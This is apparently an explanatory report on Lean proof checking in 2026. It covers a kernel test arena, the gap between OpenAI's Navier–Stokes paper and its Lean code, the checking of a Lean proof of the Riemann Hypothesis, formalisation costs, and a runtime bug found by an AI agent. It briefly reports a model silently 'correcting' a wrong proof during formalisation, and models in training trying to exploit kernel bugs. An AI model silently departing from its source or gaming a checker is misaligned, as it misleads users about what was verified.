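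| Lean's official kernel (4.35.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.6 min |
| nano-lean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | 2 | 1 | 44 | did not finish |

Because the ranking puts soundness first, a checker that accepts an invalid proof ranks below one that rejects valid proofs. This places lean4lean above vow-lean-kernel, even though lean4lean made seven mistakes and vow-lean-kernel made two. The speeds also weaken Bailey's objection about cost, since nano-lean checks all of Mathlib in about a minute. The repaired official kernel still accepts Mathlib, so the library's theorems do not depend on the faults that Lean's developers fixed in July.

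Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and one of these, metalean-fast, still accepted the test based on the Collatz file. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did all the work on vow-lean-kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs. A model can now write most of a proof checker, but the developers' description of the checker is not a good reason to trust it.

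A checker with a perfect score can still have a fault that nobody has thought of, because the tests are based on faults that people have already found. For example, no test for the Collatz fault existed until someone had found the fault.

Breitner also notes that it isn't always clear what a checker should do. There is no complete specification, so developers often have to treat the official kernel as the reference, including its oddities. The Arena therefore has 30 further tests of unusual cases with no expected result. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* describes one of these cases, which is related to the Collatz fault but was not covered by the July repair. The official kernel rejects it and nanoda accepts it, but nobody has derived `False` from it, so a disagreement between two checkers doesn't necessarily mean that either is unsound.

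### Proving a checker sound

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a checker is sound. con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust, both come with soundness proofs. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those no one has thought to test. Both declined nine tests in the Arena but gave no wrong verdicts on the others.

A soundness proof should expose the kind of omission behind the Collatz file. A proof that every definition the checker accepts is well formed has to cover each part of the definition. If the checker never examines one of the parts, the proof can't be completed. Carneiro's unfinished proofs about lean4lean have already helped find and fix one soundness fault in this way.

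The user still has to trust some things that the proof doesn't establish. The proof is about the checker's source code or a mathematical model of it, so the user relies on the compiler and the hardware to run the program as written. The program must also read the exported file correctly. Since a proof assistant can't fully establish the consistency of its own logic, the proof also depends on an assumption about that consistency.

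Some kernel also has to check the soundness proof. The Arena uses con-leche as one of its test files, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accept it. If people wrote the proof in good faith, an undiscovered kernel fault is unlikely to have affected it, because they would have to have triggered the fault by accident. If a model wrote the proof and nobody reviewed it, it would count as possibly malicious under Lean's guide and need the same precautions as any other proof from a model.

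## What did machine checking settle in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann Hypothesis claims?

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to judge two claims about Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude, and published it only in Lean. Lean accepted both proofs, but OpenAI's Lean proof differed from its paper, and Alpöge's argument had no version that people could read.

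### A blow-up under a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

with the extra condition that the fluid does not compress. The term (u·∇)u can feed energy into ever smaller and faster swirls, while ν∆u smooths them out. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* recounts that Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it stays smooth for ever or can reach infinite speed after a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

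On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents, working together for 88 hours, had proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up in finite time under some smooth outside force.

The theorem is hard to prove because the force must stay smooth even when the flow stops being smooth. Without that requirement, one could simply choose any incompressible flow that blows up, calculate how far it is from satisfying the equation without a force, and call the difference f. But that force would usually become infinite along with the flow.

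The Clay Institute's official description of the problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, any one of which would settle it:

- A: with no force, every smooth initial flow in infinite space has a smooth solution for all time.
- B: the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in infinite space, there are a smooth initial flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.
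- D: the same breakdown occurs for periodic flows.

Statements C and D of the prize problem let a solver choose an external force to prove breakdown, while the statements about smooth solutions allow no force. OpenAI's theorem is of this breakdown kind, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". Erdős problem 124 raised a similar difficulty, and Lean cannot settle whether the wording a proof answers is the question people had in mind.

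C and D each require that no smooth solution exist for the chosen initial flow and force, so one solution that blows up does not prove either statement on its own. OpenAI's paper therefore includes a uniqueness lemma, which shows that any two solutions of the constructed problem have the same velocity, so any other solution would also blow up.

OpenAI also announced a blow-up without any force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. It put Lean proofs of both results in a public repository and took the formal statement of its Navier–Stokes result from the Formal Conjectures repository. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from the paper.

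The announcement also started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had published related results with Alpöge hours earlier, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing of his work and pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

### Where the Lean proof departs from the paper

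On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean had not checked the written argument in OpenAI's papers. OpenAI had described its Lean code as formalising the results in those papers.

"Autoformalisation" can refer to two tasks. In the easier one, a model writes a Lean proof of a theorem, using an existing written proof as a guide. In the harder one, it translates the whole text faithfully, including every lemma and argument. A model working on the easier task revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check whether the code follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

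For example, GPT-6 Astra received an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². At x = 0, the incorrect product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, Astra silently corrected the factors, and Lean accepted the result even though the submitted proof was wrong.

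OpenAI's paper and code differ in subtler ways. At one point, the paper solves the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function that repeats periodically in two variables and N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the corresponding Lean theorems need derivatives up to order m + 5.

The paper's argument takes only a few lines. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers. Leaving out constants, and the wave of frequency zero, which is absent here:

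1. If F has bounded derivatives up to order m + 4, its wave of frequency k has size at most |k|^−(m+4).
2. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by at most |k|^m.
3. Solving the equation multiplies it by at most |k|.

The result is at most |k|^−3. Summing this over all pairs of whole numbers gives a finite total, because the exponent 3 is greater than the number of dimensions, 2. The Lean proof instead uses a general-purpose theorem with exponent 4, which requires one more derivative. The paper's stronger bound looks correct, but Lean has confirmed only the weaker one. The weaker bound must have been enough wherever the Lean proof used it, since the kernel would otherwise have rejected the later steps.

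The second difference is in the uniqueness lemma. Let w be the difference between the velocities of two supposed solutions. To show that w is zero, the paper has to bound the effect of the pressure within a region of radius about R. The paper's bound depends on R and on B_R, which measures the size of w in that region. The Lean bound also contains A_R, which measures how sharply w varies, and nothing in the paper justifies replacing A_R with B_R.

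The two proofs also use different methods here. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only a simpler version of that theorem, combined with a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivative and so introduces A_R. This may be because the kernel does not accept citations, so the author has to prove or avoid any theorem that nobody has formalised. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the period considered, while the paper's bound holds at almost every moment.

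Bastounis and colleagues also asked Astra about both passages, and each time it described the mismatch after just over three minutes. Their prompts had already stated the suspicion, so Astra's answers are weak evidence by themselves, but the team also traced both differences through the public code by hand. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it.

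Neither side concluded that the theorem was false. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find substantial mismatches in the Euler proof too, but have taken only a preliminary look at it.

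They also argue that the general problem of translating faithfully is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. A translator must resolve ambiguities in the text, and whether an expression makes sense can depend on a question that no program can answer in general. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but not checking a particular translation, as their own comparison shows.

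The mismatch matters most to people who want to reuse parts of the proof. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, construct a blow-up near any given smooth flow. They make the given flow vanish in a small region and put a rescaled copy of OpenAI's solution there, so that the two do not interact. This requires a solution that fits inside a bounded region, not just any flow that blows up. Lean guarantees this property only if a theorem in the code includes it. Anyone who cites the bound with m + 4 derivatives also has to rely on the paper's argument, because Lean checked a different bound.

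Other mathematicians are writing their own papers on the subject. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and *Part II* (both 2026) present a construction in two stages, first an approximate solution and then a correction, and cite OpenAI's manuscript.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 175,187 files

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website on 20 November. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October, the main breakthrough came on 15 November, and the extension to a more general statement followed the next day. The Lean library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

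Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the approach. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, but his proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many were needed. Mint (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By his own admission, he had yet to master Claude's share of the argument. He described it from a summary that a machine had written, and cautioned that the description "might make zero sense".

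The library proves five theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these relatives of the zeta function, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Alpöge calls the second claim the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians also use that name for claims about wider classes of functions, which his theorems do not cover.

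On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times wrote that reviewers would probably need weeks to check the statement and look for gaps and extra assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

### The checks in order

Two first-hand records describe the checking. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), whose entries up to 22:05 UTC on 20 November give the result and time of each check. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the statement. The communities applied four criteria from a Xena Project post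 of 12 November, eight days before the claim: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

The statement of Alpöge's theorem is `RiemannHypothesis`, the Mathlib definition that Loeffler and Stoll had reported in March 2025, so experts had had more than a year and a half to examine it. A dishonest or mistaken author could still change the meaning of the definition without editing its three lines, by altering another definition it depends on, such as that of the zeta function. To rule this out, Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

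Members of the community also wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Head Topics, Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test is useful because a formal statement that was too weak would probably not imply them.

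**Compilation.** All 175,187 files compiled without errors under Lean 4.33.1, and the last one finished at 16:43 UTC on 20 November.

The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The list of axioms was especially important here because Lean 4.33.1 still had the fault behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a proof that used that fault would have had a fourth axiom on its list.

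By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had independently compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. A fault in one person's computer therefore can't explain the result. Malicious code in the library could still have interfered with every build in the same way, so the communities also checked the exported proof.

The exported file is about 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. Sutherland published it with a digital fingerprint so that anyone can confirm they are checking the same file.

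The table shows the state of the checks at 22:05 UTC on 20 November. Its last column shows whether anyone has published a proof that the checker is sound. That column follows the joint statement and Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026).

| Checker | What it read | Result | Soundness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 | no |
| Lean's kernel | full export | still running | no |
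| nanoda | full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | no |
| con-leche, newest version | full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | yes |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | full export | declined | yes |
| lean4lean | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 | not yet published |

The two older programs could not check the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions. Lean4lean at first reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

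### Conflicting accounts of the checks

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had checked the export. Sutherland's run of that kernel had not finished the evening before, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says his update of 22 November still listed it as unfinished. Comparator's full run was also unfinished. The log therefore does not support the joint statement's claim about the kernel, though someone else may have completed a run that the log does not include.

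A run of up to three days would be normal for Lean's kernel, so the delay is not a sign of trouble. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which amounts to as much as 37 hours of work for a single thread. Lean's kernel uses only one thread, and it took about twice as long as nanoda to check Mathlib in the Arena's tests.

The missing result also matters less than it may seem, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every compiled file. The run on the export would have added protection against corrupted files or interference from code in the library, but nanoda and con-leche had accepted the export by then.

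The two records also differ on con-ron. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had examined the proof, but Sutherland's log shows only the older version, which declined. A newer version may have checked the proof overnight, as the newest con-leche had that evening.

Con-leche and con-ron do have soundness proofs, as the press reported. The proofs show that neither checker can accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, started on the problem in July, when AI models were finding bugs in Lean's kernel. He first tried to build a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but it was too slow. On 3 December, he wrote that the soundness proof for lean4lean was rumoured to be complete, but that AI alone had done the work and nobody had published it.

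Breitner also says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring for a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read, though de Moura has said that models in training do sometimes try. Either way, a false proof would have had to get past Lean's kernel, a separately written kernel and a checker with a soundness proof.

Sutherland used Claude Code, a program built on Anthropic's model, to help check a proof that was also written with Anthropic's model. Readers can repeat the checks because he published the files, logs and commands. If they had to trust his report, the overlap would be a serious weakness. Someone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can build con-leche from source in about two minutes, and checking the proof took under four minutes on 64 threads.

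### What the certificate left open

The certificate does not explain why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Mint quotes Alpöge as saying he presented "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He released only the Lean code because the written version was a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. He says he intends to understand the argument and write it properly. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

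The Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on that date. Before it considers a prize, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Passing every checker does not by itself meet these conditions. No one had found an error in the proof, and the institute's listing does not imply one.

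### How each claim would have stood without Lean

Without a Lean proof, specialists would have had to referee OpenAI's paper. That was realistic, since it had 166 pages and several people were already working on closely related problems. But they would have had good reason to suspect a gap, because models' written proofs often fail at the deciding step. No paper was available to read on the afternoon of the announcement. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean proofs its rivals had already published. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster had held back a further result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, because its Lean verification had not finished.

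OpenAI later announced, on 26 October, that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until the proof is released, Hindustan Times notes, it is unclear how seriously outsiders should take the claim.

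Referees could not practically have checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Reading the machine-written draft at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. If errors on different pages were independent, at most about one page in 2.4 million could contain an error for the whole draft to have a 90 per cent chance of being error-free. Without machine checking, readers would have had to rely on the four-page note, whose author doubted his own account of the crucial steps. Mathematicians might have found ideas worth pursuing in the note, but they could not have used it to determine whether the proof was correct.

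## How much can be checked formally, and at what cost?

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann Hypothesis claims both came with complete Lean proofs, but most published mathematics has none. Lean's axioms are strong enough for nearly all of it, so the obstacle is the work of writing formal proofs. The amount of work depends mainly on how much of a proof's background is already in the library.

### What the library lacks

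If Mathlib lacks a theorem, an author can add it as a hypothesis and prove a conditional result. A missing definition is worse, because the author cannot state the theorem without it. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard describes spending most of 2025 with several colleagues on one object that Mathlib lacked, a space of automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions). They defined it in Lean and worked on proving that it is finite-dimensional, which mathematicians had known since the 1960s.

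In 2026, one result was formalised first by assuming a missing theorem and then by proving it. An OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Xena Project recounts that Logical Intelligence had the whole argument in Lean by 26 May, but with one deep theorem of number theory as an assumption. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory. Formalising these had seemed a fantasy to Buzzard in 2025. A month after the first formalisation, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the model Sol to a proof with no assumptions beyond the axioms. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, compared with the 2.3 million lines written for Mathlib over nine years.

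### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof. De Bruijn expected it to stay roughly constant from the start of a textbook to the end, because later chapters can cite earlier ones in both versions. Freek Wiedijk later measured it on a few texts, compressing the files first so that long names and spacing would not count, and found a factor of about four.

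At 40 lines to a printed page, a factor of four would mean about 160 formal lines per page. Recent machine-written proofs are far longer than that. The ordinary proof of the unit distance result is 18 pages long, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. For Navier–Stokes, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that formalisation and verification took 17 hours. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Lean version has hundreds of thousands of lines.

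| Result | Written proof | Lean proof | Time to formalise | Lean lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 18 pages | 1.2 million lines | 3 weeks | 67,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 150 pages | 13 million lines | 11 days | 87,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 166 pages | hundreds of thousands of lines | 17 hours | 1,000 to 6,000 |

These figures count lines in uncompressed files, so they are only roughly comparable with Wiedijk's. Epoch AI attributes the length of the unit distance proof mainly to the deep theorem that nobody had formalised. But adding 100 pages to the page count for that theorem still gives about 10,000 lines per page, about sixty times the textbook rate. The theorem also relies on unformalised background, and models write long-winded Lean.

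### From Kepler to Fermat

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of stacked oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. In 2003 Hales started a project to formalise the whole argument in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The project finished in August 2014, after about eleven years, and the published account had 22 authors.

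Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. People occasionally set priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores theorem statements in a graph. An agent picks a statement and proves it from other statements in the graph, which may still be unproved. This lets dozens of agents work at once, but a false statement can waste the effort of every agent that relies on it, so agents usually checked statements before anyone worked on them. On the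 last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample.

On the platform, "proved" means only that a theorem follows from the statements directly below it, so the team went outside the platform to recompile everything and then build it as a single project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, resting on the three standard axioms. Comparator and nanoda accepted the result. Buzzard compiled the code himself and had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found only a convenience tactic.

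### Eleven days against five years

Buzzard has £1 million to run his own Fermat project from 2024 to 2029, and said Anthropic may have spent more. The agents wrote about six billion tokens (fragments of text). The Next Web estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the public rate for a comparable model. That estimate excludes the cost of training the model and the text the agents read, which providers also charge for.

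The two projects have different goals. Buzzard explains in a post, quoted in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), that he had promised his funder to reduce the theorem only as far as results known in the 1980s. Anthropic's proof goes much further in that respect. But Buzzard had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 account instead. It also adapts 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one, so the 11-day result includes some of that human work.

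The speed is still remarkable. On the tenth day, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had estimated would take weeks. The method can also work on a small budget. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Whether this work makes the next formalisation cheaper is less clear. Buzzard told Anthropic that such machine-written developments are now "robust enough to be built upon", and the Fermat proof has many layers that build on each other. To get there, the agents formalised modular curves, Néron models and other objects that Mathlib lacked. But they proved the deep theorems only in the special cases they needed, and Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, lists several other obstacles to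 reuse:

- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26 per cent of the proof files, and 19 per cent needed individual repair.
- A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

Mathlib cannot take the proof as it stands. The Next Web reports that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI and already has about 3,000 open contributions. Models can now formalise mathematics much faster than people can review it for Mathlib, so the next project may have to depend on unmaintained files or prove the same results again. The Riemann Hypothesis library is even longer than this proof, at 17 million lines.

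### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some unformalised results could contain errors.

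The sign error mentioned earlier invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used, and OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. It also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, though OpenAI and the experts may both have found it.

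Neither Mint nor Fakti reports which of these 17 papers had Lean proofs. The three withdrawn papers probably had none, because Lean's kernel would not accept an argument that fails because of a wrong sign. It is less clear whether the 14 revised papers had them. A paper can have a wrong citation or a wrong step in its prose even if Lean has accepted a proof of its main theorem, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and code showed. The known errors therefore do not give an error rate for papers with Lean proofs or for papers without them.

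Sutherland, who kept the log of the Riemann Hypothesis checks, expects most of the 722 to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are likely to have a higher error rate than the full set. Suppose 90 per cent of the main results are right and only right ones have Lean proofs. Removing the 42 per cent with Lean proofs leaves 58 per cent of the results, including all the wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 10 to 17 per cent. Many of the remaining results may be correct but depend on background that Mathlib lacks, and a reader cannot tell which ones these are.

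Reading the papers is not always enough to check the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a favourite problem among those solved but could not understand the paper. When the article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, the model's answer described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". The model's error rate on such judgements is unknown, so its answer does not settle whether the result is wrong.

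### Novelty, credit and explanation

A Lean proof would not resolve several other complaints about the release. According to Infobae, mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how selectively the 372 families were chosen.

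The choice of definitions also still needs human attention, because a kernel does not check whether a definition is general enough to be useful. The theorems labeled "Ribet" and "Mazur" in Claude's Fermat proof are restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The narrow definitions cannot weaken the final theorem, because its statement does not use them, but they make the intermediate results less useful to anyone else.

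A kernel also doesn't check who had an idea first, since Lean requires a proof of every lemma but not its source. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean certificates. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. According to Computational Complexity, mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. This may establish when someone had a proof, but not whose ideas are in it.

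When a model summarizes its own formal proof in ordinary language, the proof system does not check the summary. The Fermat proof uses work by Barry Mazur, who has two known arguments, from 1977 and 1978. Hours after the agents had finished that part, a human reviewer remarked that the proof did not use the 1978 argument, which Claude thought people usually cite here. Claude reread the formal statements and agreed that the proof followed the 1977 argument. A summary that named the wrong argument would have sounded plausible, and the Lean proof would still have passed every check. A program can list the lemmas that a Lean proof uses, so readers can test a claim about which results the proof depends on, but they have no such test for a claim about which idea makes it work.

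### Reasoning from recorded data

Most factual claims, such as how many goals a football team scored, cannot be derived from mathematical axioms alone, so a kernel can check them only if it is given the relevant facts. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes EG-VAR, a system that takes these facts from recorded tool outputs.

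Suppose someone asks how many more goals one team scored than another, and a table gives 3 and 1. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question into a formal goal with a blank for the answer.
2. The model calls a tool that reads the two cells. Ordinary software, which the model cannot alter, records the tool's results as axioms.
3. Another set of axioms, called lifts, connects cells to the world. One might be that if this cell contains 3, the team scored three goals. A curator prepares the lifts for each table in advance.
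4. The model proposes the answer 2 and a Lean proof of it.
5. If the kernel accepts the proof, EG-VAR labels the answer "verified". If no attempt succeeds within the limit, it abstains.

Ren states two guarantees: every verified answer depends on at least one recorded tool call, and every step from the recorded results to the answer is a valid deduction from the declared axioms. Only the software can record a tool call, so the model cannot invent a cell value and have it certified.

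EG-VAR's guarantees assume that Lean's kernel, the software that runs the tools, and the lifts are all correct. Ren lists three failures the guarantees do not cover: a formal goal that does not match the question, a wrong lift, and corrupted data that passes the software's checks. If someone typed 3 in the table instead of 2, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a false answer. In mathematics, a user can insist that proofs use only three standard axioms, but here the data and their interpretation are also axioms, and someone has to check them by other means.

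Ren tested the system on 120 questions about tables. With goals that matched the questions, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no kernel answered 114 correctly. Ren also altered values in tables to see whether models would follow the table or their memory. EG-VAR followed the table every time, and one model, Sonnet, did so in 80 to 90 per cent of cases when it had only the tools. This second test measured faithfulness to the source, so the answers counted as correct were false about the world.

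When a language model also had to write the formal goals, Sonnet got them wrong for four of 120 questions (3.3 per cent) and Opus for two (1.7 per cent). Ren counts another 4.2 per cent as ambiguous. The paper's subtitle refers to a path toward eliminating hallucination in empirical inference. EG-VAR rules out one kind of hallucination, a verified answer with no recorded evidence behind it, but a misread question can still lead to a well-supported answer to a different question.

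### Bugs outside a proved program

A program is a mathematical object, so a kernel can check claims about what the program computes. This used to be expensive. De Moura told Superinteressante that when he worked at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worth doing only for critical code such as cryptography.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct. One main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times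 on automatically varied inputs, many of them malformed.

The agent found no memory faults in the program's own Lean code, but it found two bugs. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. That part doesn't check the data size recorded in the archive, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

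The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, and a 64-bit computer does this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. If a file specifies n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more into them, which can overwrite other data in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then.

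The theorem about compression is true, but it covers only data that the program itself has compressed, and an attacker can supply a file made some other way. To prove the archive reader correct, someone would have had to specify what it should do with such a file. Even that proof would have covered only the Lean code, so the runtime fault would have remained.

A mathematician can avoid relying on Lean's runtime by exporting a proof and checking it with nanoda, which does not use that runtime. The blogger's claim that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct is therefore true only for people who rely on Lean alone. Users of lean-zip do have to trust the runtime, because the program itself runs on it.

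## What does an accepted proof entitle a reader to believe?

The users of lean-zip had a true theorem about a program that could still crash, because the theorem covered less than they needed. A reader of checked mathematics also has to know how far the checker's verdict reaches. Getting from "the checker accepted this proof" to "this theorem is true" takes four premises:

1. Lean's logic, with its three standard axioms, is consistent, so nobody can derive a contradiction in it.
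2. The checker follows the rules of that logic.
3. The run took place as reported, on the file in question.
4. The formal statement means what the reader takes it to mean.

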